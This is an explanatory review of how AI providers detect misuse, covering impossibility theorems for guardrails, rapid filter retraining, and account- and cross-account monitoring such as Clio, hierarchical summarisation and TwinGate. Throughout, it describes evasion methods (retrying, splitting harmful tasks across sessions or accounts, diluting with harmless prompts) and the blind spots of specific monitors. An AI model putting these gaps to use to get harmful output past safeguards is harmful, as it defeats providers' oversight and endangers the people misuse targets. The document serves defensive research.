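*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails around AI systems. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced the paper's result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

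1. A policy blocks a set of prompts, called Γ. This set is infinite, because anyone can add harmless text to a blocked prompt and get a longer prompt that also belongs in Γ.
2. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.
3. For a prompt *x* in Γ and a number *n*, let *T* be the statement that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So *T* is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
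4. Now write a program that searches through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*. This program consists of some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that no program under a million bits can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of *T*, even though *T* is true of infinitely many prompts.

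These steps follow a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. *T* is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. Also, every prompt in the argument belongs to Γ, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. He mentions a more relevant statement, that *x* is an adversarial prompt the policy classifies as unacceptable, but never uses it in the proof.

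A filter that blocks everything has an infinite Γ, *T* is still unprovable for large *n*, and all five steps hold. But no prompt gets past it, so the five steps don't prove that some harmful prompt always gets through. Vassilev's second version, for systems that accept prompts of limited length, has the same gap. In one of its two cases, *T* is unprovable only because it is false. The claim in NIST's announcement may well be true of every useful filter, but this theorem does not prove it.

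A meaningful limit must therefore also require that legitimate requests pass. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a condition in its study of defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Its proofs, checked with the proof-checking software Lean, show that under certain mathematical assumptions about the space of prompts, no such defence can treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe. As the paper notes, a defence that could change safe prompts freely could succeed by turning every prompt into the same harmless one. The theorem does not cover classifiers that reject prompts, so it has little bearing on most of the filters in use.

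Even if Vassilev's conclusion did follow, it would not favour monitoring over filters, because he counts monitoring, anomaly detection and audit trails among the guardrails the theorem covers. He also recommends updating the rules continually because a prompt that defeats the old ones may fail against the new ones, which is sensible advice that does not depend on Gödel.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

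This matters because providers want filters that use much less computation than the model. But the theorem shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The limit also seems not to apply to a probe that reads the model's activations, since the probe uses computation the model has already done. It might not apply to a reviewer who examines an exchange afterwards either, because no user is waiting and the review can use as much computation as it needs. But that advantage would come from having more time, not from comparing many exchanges.

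In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a theorem about AI agents that write programs and submit them to a gatekeeper, which reads the code and decides whether it may run. One rule might be that a program must never perform some forbidden action. Consider a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. More generally, a gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

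A gatekeeper that watches programs run can eventually catch every violation of a prohibition, but no finite set of checkable rules can identify every safe program in advance. The gatekeeper can still block everything harmful by refusing whatever it cannot prove safe, but it will then refuse some legitimate programs too. If it does not have to approve every safe program, it needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Limiting how long programs may run makes every case decidable in principle, but a gatekeeper that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them to the limit.

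Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, a test that ran each program for 128 steps missed no violations. Against programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that used less than the full time limit was wrong at every limit tested. The theorem concerns programs, not prompts, but the contrast is relevant to filters too, because a very low error rate on ordinary cases does not rule out certain failure against someone who designs a case for that filter.

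### How quickly can developers update a filter?

A developer can retrain a small filter much faster than the model it protects. Peng and colleagues tested how much retraining helps when the developer has seen only one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They used a language model to generate up to 1,000 similar attacks from each example, aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained a guard model on these attacks and on ordinary prompts.

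The success rate of attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from the generated attacks. When the team trained on the original examples alone, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds. Adding the generated attacks reduced this to about 1.3%. But the researchers prepared the modified versions in advance, so the test didn't include anyone searching for new gaps in the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work might be able to exploit them.

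*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that updates a commercial guardrail in live use, made by the Chinese technology company Sangfor. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write some 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts. Checking and selecting the texts takes another three hours, and retraining takes about six. The whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

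The system releases a new version only if that version's F1 score on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats: three new kinds of content and three new ways of disguising a request.

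| New threat | F1 before the updates | F1 after all six updates | F1 of the largest Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 99.1% | 21.2% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 99.2% | 55.4% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.2% | 63.2% |
| Three new disguises | 58.0–84.1% | 96.2–97.9% | 77.6–93.4% |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to selection, since the original filter had let these threats through. Qwen3Guard's low scores on the content categories may reflect a different definition of harm as much as outdated training. Selection and differing definitions are much less likely to explain the gains from updating. Scores on six general safety tests changed little, so the filter kept its older abilities. However, the system handles only single requests and single-turn exchanges, so it has not been shown to keep up with attacks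 that develop over a conversation.

Updating a detector to catch one family of attacks can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when they changed the reference examples a detector uses for comparison. Ming and colleagues guard against it by retraining from the base model for each update, on data kept from every earlier threat.

The 16 hours also exclude the time it takes to notice a threat, because they start only when staff begin investigating it. Sangfor learns of new disguises from customers, its own testers, research papers and security forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, software compares live conversations with the training data and groups the unusual ones. It alerts staff only after a group reaches 30 conversations.

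Other automatic triggers also miss some cases. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learns from prompts that look unlike its training data. The guardrail needed a median of only two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, but it never began to adapt when Ming and colleagues tested it on the two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that watches for changes in a classifier's scores. It detected real jailbreaks, but the researchers had inserted them from a fixed point in a stream of prompts, and an abrupt change like that is easier to detect than a gradual one.

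Fast updating therefore depends on the provider examining traffic across conversations. This need not involve tracking individual users, since Sangfor's software groups conversations by content rather than by account.

According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that organisations employ red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), continuously update guardrails against whatever the teams discover, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks take more resources to find than adversaries have, which does not require a filter that blocks every attack.

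### Which arguments survive fast updates?

Updating filters works well against new wordings. Weekly retraining was enough for the gradual changes of 2023, and Sangfor's system closed most sudden gaps within a day of confirming them. The remaining weakness is the time before anyone notices a new attack.

Rapid response only partly addresses retrying. At one attempt a minute, 1,000 attempts take about 17 hours, roughly as long as Sangfor's fastest update. An adversary facing the 1-in-1,000 filter would therefore have about a 63% chance of succeeding in that time, and no update would begin until someone noticed the new attack. How much this matters depends on the misuse. A spammer needs thousands of successful requests, so closing the gap the next day limits the harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious damage. In those cases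 the provider needs a filter that is very hard to pass, or a limit on attempts that takes effect before one succeeds.

The argument from combinations still holds in full, because no update lets a stateless filter see the other pieces. Vassilev's theorem does not show that a harmful prompt must get through. The theorems of Ball and colleagues and of Pérez-Acle do hold, and updates cannot remove the limits they describe, but these are worst cases that give no estimate of how often real filters fail. They also give no reason to prefer behaviour-based monitoring, which has finite rules and limited computation too. The reason to use monitoring is that the provider needs to know what the same person has already asked to detect retries and combinations.

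## How does monitoring turn usage records into a finding of misuse?

A provider must use its logs to detect retries and split-request misuse (a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless). The logs record prompts, answers, times and account details, but they don't label whether a notice was written for a bank or a fraudster. Monitoring software therefore searches them for signs that are more common in misuse than in honest use. It combines these signs, from one account or several, until the evidence is strong enough to justify review by a person.

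### Three kinds of signal

Some signs of misuse are patterns of use, meaning who sends requests, how many they send and when. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts used for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Groups of these accounts sent synchronised traffic, behaved identically and shared payment methods, which suggested that one organisation was spreading its work across them. Account details can also match evidence from outside the service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions an email address that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for users who repeatedly come close to a request limit without exceeding it, and users who cost far more than normal to serve without completing more tasks, but they have not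 tested these signals.

Prompt evolution is how a user's requests change over time. The clearest sign of misuse is a series of near-copies of a request the service has already refused. Software can measure how similar two requests are by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. For example, "confirm your card" and "confirm your cart" are one change apart. A paraphrase such as "please verify your payment details" is many changes away, so a monitor also needs to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Zhang and colleagues also propose looking for a sudden change of purpose, for instance from general questions to running code or requesting sensitive data.

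The form and type of an account's outputs can be a sign of misuse even when the topic is harmless. An account that receives thousands of answers built on one template may be filling a database rather than reading them. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how much the wording of an account's answers overlaps. In Anthropic's distillation cases, some accounts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which is useful as training data. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posted political content under invented identities. The same accounts also requested code to automate logins on several social media platforms, and used ChatGPT to extract usernames, add links to them and format the results for worksheets. A filter for political content would not have flagged the code or worksheet requests, because they contained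 no political text.

All of these signs have innocent explanations. Colleagues share a company credit card, a nurse rewords a question that a filter wrongly refused, and an online shop orders 5,000 product descriptions from one template. Several signs together are harder to explain. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to reason transparently from real data. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. But an innocent explanation is very unlikely when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

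### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account misuses the service for every 100,000 that do not. Before the monitor examines anything, the odds that a given account is misusing the service are 1 to 100,000. The account then makes ten requests, each three times as likely to come from someone misusing the service as from an honest user. If the requests are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 for each one:

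(1 / 100,000) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049 / 100,000 ≈ 0.59

Odds of 0.59 to 1 are a probability of 0.59 / 1.59, or about 37%. A filter that examined only one of the requests would have odds of 3 to 100,000, which are too low to justify blocking anyone. The ten requests together justify a closer look, although 63% of accounts with such a record would still belong to honest users.

The calculation is fragile because any error in the ratio compounds with each request. If each request were 2.5 times as likely under misuse rather than three, the probability would be about 9%.

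A more serious problem is that real requests are not independent. Someone who trains bank staff to recognise fraud might ask for a fake account notice, and having asked for one, will probably ask for nine more. The first request is some evidence of misuse, because few honest users make it. The other nine add little, because an honest user who makes the first is almost as likely to continue as a fraudster is. If each later request multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the result is

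(1 / 100,000) × 3 × 1.2⁹ ≈ 15.5 / 100,000

or about 1 to 6,500. The same ten requests now give a probability of roughly 0.015% instead of 37%. A monitor that multiplies as if requests were independent will therefore be far too confident, and most of all about people whose honest work keeps returning to a sensitive subject.

The example also assumes that the account made no other requests. If 1% of honest requests look like these, an honest account with 1,000 requests will contain about ten of them. The other 990 are also evidence, mostly in the user's favour, and a monitor that keeps only the suspicious requests discards that evidence. But a monitor that averages over all requests can miss an adversary who makes a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones. Methods for tracking an account differ mainly in how they handle repetition and in whether they accumulate suspicious requests or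 average over all requests.

### Following one account

The simplest method counts how often a filter has flagged each account. Microsoft offers this to businesses that build products on its hosted models. Its dashboard gives each of a business's users an abuse score from 0 to 1, shows how the score has changed, and lists the number and share of abusive requests in each category of harm. The share matters because heavy users get more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests will flag about 20 out of 40,000, so 12 flags would be unremarkable for an account with 40,000 requests but alarming for one with 40. Microsoft advises businesses to check the score against other information before they slow down or suspend anyone.

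A monitor can use weaker evidence if it keeps the filter's score for each exchange instead of only the verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching how safety scores change from turn to turn, since a conversation may move gradually towards something that the model would have refused at the start. One standard way to do this is to keep a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*)

Here *s*ₜ is the harm score of turn *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary conversation. Scores below *k* bring the total down, but never below zero. With *k* = 0.2, a conversation might develop like this:

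| Turn | Harm score of the turn | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A filter that blocks scores above 0.7 would pass all five turns if it checked each one separately, but the running total exceeds 0.7 at the fifth. A novelist whose plot turns violent could produce the same scores. The total also resets to zero when the user starts a new conversation, unless the service stores it with the account. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, observe that defences against gradual attacks have become sophisticated, but most still cover only a single conversation.

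If a monitor judges a whole account but keeps only the most recent prompts, it loses a harmful request once enough ordinary ones have followed it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) keep the most suspicious prompts instead. Their store holds up to 30 prompts of any age, and a classifier reads them from most to least harmful whenever a new request comes in. Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 prompts.

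The store solves the problem of forgetting but makes long-standing customers look worse. It keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, and the 30 worst out of 400 will look more alarming than the 30 worst out of 40, even if both users are honest. To correct for this, the classifier would need the user's total number of prompts as an input. Near-copies of one suspicious prompt can also fill most of the places and push out prompts that would have revealed a different part of the task.

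Isak and Dressman avoid that difficulty by recording what an account has obtained rather than which prompts looked worst. Experts first list the components that each kind of misuse requires. Phishing, for instance, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The monitor combines these marks with those from earlier sessions, and a component already marked present stays that way. A second password form doesn't change the record, and neither does any number of harmless answers. When an account has a set fraction of the components for any kind of misuse, the monitor flags the account, and a reviewer can see which components it has.

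Reading answers instead of prompts also helps because people can easily give a false reason for a request, but a working password form is the same whatever reason they gave. Isak and Dressman therefore want to keep intent and capability as separate signals.

Their inventory handles repeats, but not honest projects that need several components. A web developer at a bank may build a login form, write customer emails and look up hosting instructions in the same week. These requests are no more independent than the fraud trainer's, but the inventory still counts them as three pieces of evidence. The total also isn't adjusted for how much else the account has done, so a busy agency will collect components faster than a hobbyist.

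### Grouping conversations across users

None of these methods can reveal that 200 accounts are all doing the same thing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the five-step system that Anthropic uses to find such groups.

1. Clio records several facts about each conversation, called facets. Software computes some of them directly, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes others, such as a short description of the task.
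2. Clio computes an embedding of each description. A standard algorithm called *k*-means then divides the conversations into clusters whose members lie close together.
3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.
5. An analyst explores them on a map and can colour them by another facet, such as the share of requests that the model refused.

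Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. For safety work, Anthropic drops some of Clio's privacy protections so that a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster of conversations back to the accounts involved.

In one case, Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts using an identical, complicated prompt structure. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In a third case, the traffic of several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings,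 it grouped several of these conversations even though their formats would have kept a text-matching search from finding them.

A cluster can justify further investigation, but it does not establish misuse. Two hundred students working on the same assignment would also form a cluster, and only account details such as payment methods and timing could distinguish them from a network of automated accounts. For this reason, Tamkin and colleagues take no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

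In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This suggests that analysts can trust Clio's description of what people discuss. The test does not measure what proportion of coordinated abuse Clio reveals, because nobody knows how much there was to find. Clio is also poor at finding a single dangerous conversation, because its clustering algorithm, *k*-means, handles outliers badly and a pattern has to appear in many conversations before it forms its own cluster.

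### Summarising exchanges, then summarising the summaries

Clio covers many users in little depth. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation to examine one user's activity closely. The immediate reason was the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

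A language model first summarises each exchange in a few hundred tokens, while the original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language. A model that could read only one original at a time can therefore read hundreds of summaries together.

The model then reads a batch of summaries, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites the exchanges that best illustrate them. The model's instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the user to one. The tiers determine which reports a person reads first.

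A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model chose its citations to support its conclusion. If a report describes a click farm and cites five suspicious sessions, but 20 random ones are ordinary website testing, the conclusion is probably wrong.

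Anthropic's safeguards staff checked the first stage by comparing summaries with the original exchanges, some from real users and some from internal tests. They rated each summary on a four-point scale and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an exchange was harmful. Even at 96%, a report built on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough. Scattered errors would seldom change the report's overall findings, but a consistent error would, for example if the model always described fake clicks as testing.

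There is less evidence for the second stage. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable indicators of how people use the service, and they measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements, but they give no figures. Since reviewers mainly examined users whose reports already looked suspicious, this comparison would be better at detecting false alarms than misuse the reports missed.

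Like every method that discards detail early, summaries can also lose information that matters later. Isak and Dressman argue that the parts of a divided task look harmless when the model produces them and become significant only beside later ones. A model that summarises Monday's session has to select what to record before the user makes Thursday's request. If it reduces a password form to "helped with a web page", the second stage cannot recover the detail. A provider that keeps the original records can go back to them, but only if something else raises suspicion first.

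### Known misuse and unusual use

Like older computer security systems, a monitor can match signatures of known misuse or look for anomalies. Isak and Dressman compare their inventory to signature matching because it finds only the kinds of misuse whose components experts have listed.

Clio is closer to anomaly detection, because nobody has to tell it what to look for. Anthropic used it this way in the months before the 2024 US elections, when it expected risks it had not foreseen. A model picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff read the clusters in search of new kinds of harm. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Anthropic removed accounts mostly for ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which was a known risk and against its rules.

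Hierarchical summarisation combines the two. Its instructions describe specific harms and also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, although its list of harms did not explicitly cover them. This works because the model has already learned, in general terms, what is dangerous. A purely statistical test for unusual activity would rate purchases of explosive precursors and rare orchids as equally strange, because it measures only how rare an activity is.

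Unusual use is mostly harmless because honest users vastly outnumber adversaries and have many rare interests. Suppose that 10 of a service's million accounts belong to adversaries, and that a monitor flags the most unusual 0.1%, or 1,000 accounts. Even if all 10 adversaries are flagged, the other 990 accounts belong to honest users, so precision is only 1%. Clio found people using Claude.ai to interpret dreams, run fantasy role-playing games and model traffic flow. Each activity is a small share of all use, and none suggests misuse.

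An activity is evidence of misuse to the extent that it is more likely under misuse than under honest use, so rarity alone is the wrong measure. If one honest user in a million translates medieval hymns, and adversaries do so equally rarely, then observing this activity does not change the odds of misuse. Misuse can also look ordinary. Businesses routinely request search-engine keywords and letters to bank customers, so a test for unusual content would give these requests low scores even when they are part of misuse.

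Searching for unusual patterns can improve the search for known ones. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers had often flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

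### From a flag to a finding

A score, a cluster or a summary can flag usage for review, but a person usually has to decide whether misuse took place, and can examine evidence that the software did not have. Anthropic says that even as automated review improves, people still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out of human review, but warns them that its detection may then be less accurate.

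According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators review a user's activity to understand what the user was doing and how, and, where the evidence allows, to identify who was responsible. They then ban the accounts and, when relevant, share their findings with governments, other investigators and the public. Anthropic has described this work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses, and its investigators have used Clio and hierarchical summarisation to search large volumes of conversations.

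Identifying the people behind a group of accounts requires different evidence from identifying the misuse. In the distillation cases, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It matched some of that data to the public profiles of a company's senior staff, and compared the timing of one campaign with another company's published product plans. Sometimes other firms had also seen the same actors on their own platforms. All of this evidence draws on information outside the conversations, so together it is closer to independent evidence than ten similar prompts from one account.

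Investigations can also begin outside the provider's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp led the company to investigate a group in Cambodia. Such a tip can change the odds of misuse more than any single request could. If one in ten accounts connected to a reliable tip is involved in misuse, the odds for each account start at 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 100,000. Three independent requests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, then raise them to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

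A provider sometimes acts before it reaches a finding. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that, for the company's most capable cybersecurity models, suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to temporary limits on access during a review. This reduces the harm an adversary can do in the meantime, but an honest security engineer may also lose access over a flag that the review later clears.

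Under Anthropic's version of zero data retention, a business customer's own staff receive and investigate the flags. Unlike the provider's reviewers, they can ask the employee what the work was for. The arrangement works better against stolen credentials and careless employees than against a customer that is itself the adversary, because such a customer would receive the flags about its own misuse.

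## Does judging a history catch what single-exchange filters miss?

Researchers simulate misuse split across several requests and compare detectors that see one request with detectors that see many. Seeing the history nearly always helps, but the gain ranges from slight to large. In one study, it raised AUC by 0.15 with one model and by 0.03 with another.

### The same requests, judged singly and together

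Brown and colleagues built their test from 50 biology questions and a smaller set on cybersecurity. They kept only the roughly 1% of candidate questions that safety-trained models refused, that several strong models without safety training answered the same way, and that weaker models usually got wrong. A model then divided each question into smaller ones. For comparison, the team also divided questions from an older set on similar subjects, which leading models almost always answer. The detector therefore had to tell one set of technical questions from another, which is much harder than telling technical questions from everyday ones.

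Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues then trained it on a fifth of the test material, which raised these to 0.76 and 0.89. This favoured the filter, because one model had written both the training examples and the test attacks. On split requests, the trained filter would still rate a random harmless request as more harmful than a random harmful one about a quarter of the time.

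The team instead had a classifier judge each user by their 30 most suspicious prompts, kept in the store described earlier. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the classifier, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained 8-billion-parameter guard model. Brown and colleagues found that stronger models make better use of the stored prompts. To detect a plan, a model has to work out how the requests fit together.

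A larger model is not always better, though. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a system that finds related earlier requests and shows them to a classifier with the current one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 843 harmful cases and 81 of about 900 harmless ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged only 32 harmless cases but missed 457 harmful ones. Both models' instructions stated that the requests came from one larger task, an advantage that a deployed monitor would lack.

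The classifier must also be able to recognise harm that is spread across steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on harmful tasks divided into steps. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged only 27% when given every step. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17%, which suggests that they were limited by their training rather than their size.

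*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web search. On split tasks, a monitor given only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one given the whole conversation had 0.96. When each could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, recall rose from 78% to 96% with the history. The history added less to AUC here than in Brown and colleagues' best case, probably because an agent's individual steps can be plainly harmful, such as logging in with someone else's password. All nine models tested with both methods did better with the history, by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUC.

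### A cheap monitor for one conversation

Pramod and colleagues took their split tasks from Chen and colleagues' *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). The part they used contains 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks. Each harmful task is split into 3 to 13 requests, typically seven, and people had checked the splits.

After each request, Chen and colleagues' monitor reads the user's requests so far and estimates how likely the user is to have a harmful goal. It stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen's team tried ten models as monitors. Pramod and colleagues summarise the main result: a small model did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, if its instructions included worked examples or told it to reason step by step.

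Pramod and colleagues ran nine of these prompts on their own transcripts, using the open model Gemma 4. Five prompts caught between 93% and 95% of the harmful tasks while keeping false positives within 10%. The other four, all with worked examples, gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep their false positives within 10%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma's AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but required at least 49 times as much output. With a Qwen model, it required at least 38 times as much and slightly lowered AUC.

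The finding about small models held up better, with a model of only 2 billion parameters reaching an AUC of 0.94 when it read the whole conversation. Most of the computation goes to rereading. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once processes 30 messages of text, while one that rereads everything at each message processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465. The total grows with the square of the conversation's length, so this method suits monitoring a single task better than monitoring a year of activity on someone's account.

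### When harmful requests are rare in a history

People who misuse a service may also use it for ordinary work, and an adversary can deliberately add harmless requests. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of this mixing by varying the share of harmful prompts. The table gives each detector's precision at 90% recall.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision, prompts judged singly | Precision, users judged from the store |
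|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

When the classifier judges prompts singly, its precision falls sharply as added harmless prompts make harmful ones rarer. The store's precision stays steady, but it is measured over users rather than prompts, and adding harmless prompts to a user's history does not make harmful users rarer. A monitor that flagged every user would also have the same precision in every row, so the steady figure does not prove that the store works well.

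The last row is especially doubtful. In the main test, simulated users had at most 400 prompts each. If the same was true here, most harmful users whose rate was 1 harmful prompt in 4,000 would not have sent any harmful prompts. In every row, more than four in five of the store's flags were wrong.

Milder dilution reduces detection much less. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request between each pair of consecutive harmful requests with a probability of one half. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUC changed by no more than about 0.01. But about two-thirds of the requests were still harmful, so this result doesn't show how well detection would work on an account where only 1 in 100 requests is harmful.

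### Searching traffic from many accounts

Storing a user's history works only if the provider can trace the user's requests to one account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that earlier successes came in tests where the monitor could see the adversary's whole history. A provider that can't link a user's requests can instead compare each request with requests from other users.

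In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. They assembled 3.62 million requests, including about 604,000 unrelated harmless queries and the pieces of about 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,700 harmful ones. They trained their system on 80% of this data and tested it on tasks it had not seen.

TwinGate converts each request into two embeddings and checks them in turn:

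1. An ordinary embedding represents the request's literal meaning. If it nearly matches an earlier request, the system repeats the earlier verdict. This keeps common harmless questions from raising alarms merely because many people ask them.
2. If there is no such match, the system uses the other embedding, which comes from a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close together even when their topics differ. During training, harmless requests served only as examples to keep away from. If the new request lies close enough to any earlier one, the system blocks it.

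On the test data, TwinGate had a recall above 76% and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A harmful task counts as caught if the system blocks at least one of its pieces. The first piece normally passes because there is nothing yet to compare it with. In a test that split each task in only one way, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the adversary already had one or two answers. Requiring three close matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 51%. Adversaries who knew how the system worked succeeded at most 18% of the time.

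A monitor that used a fixed window of recent requests wrongly flagged more than 10%. This comparison is weaker evidence against windowed monitoring than it appears, because Sun and colleagues based that monitor on Chen and colleagues' method, which follows one user's conversation. In anonymous traffic, neighbouring requests usually come from different users, so a window over them contains little useful history.

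TwinGate is also fast, handling more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, compared with about 200 for filters built on much larger models. Memory is a tighter constraint. One processor with 40 GB of memory can hold about 6 million requests, or about an hour of traffic at that rate. Merging similar entries could extend this to about four hours, since accuracy held up when the database kept a quarter of its entries. A provider could buy more memory, but would need a great deal of it to catch an adversary who waits a week between requests.

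*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also compares requests across accounts, but leaves the final judgement to a language model. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion, and software groups requests with similar embeddings. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, the language model reads the most suspicious ones together. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

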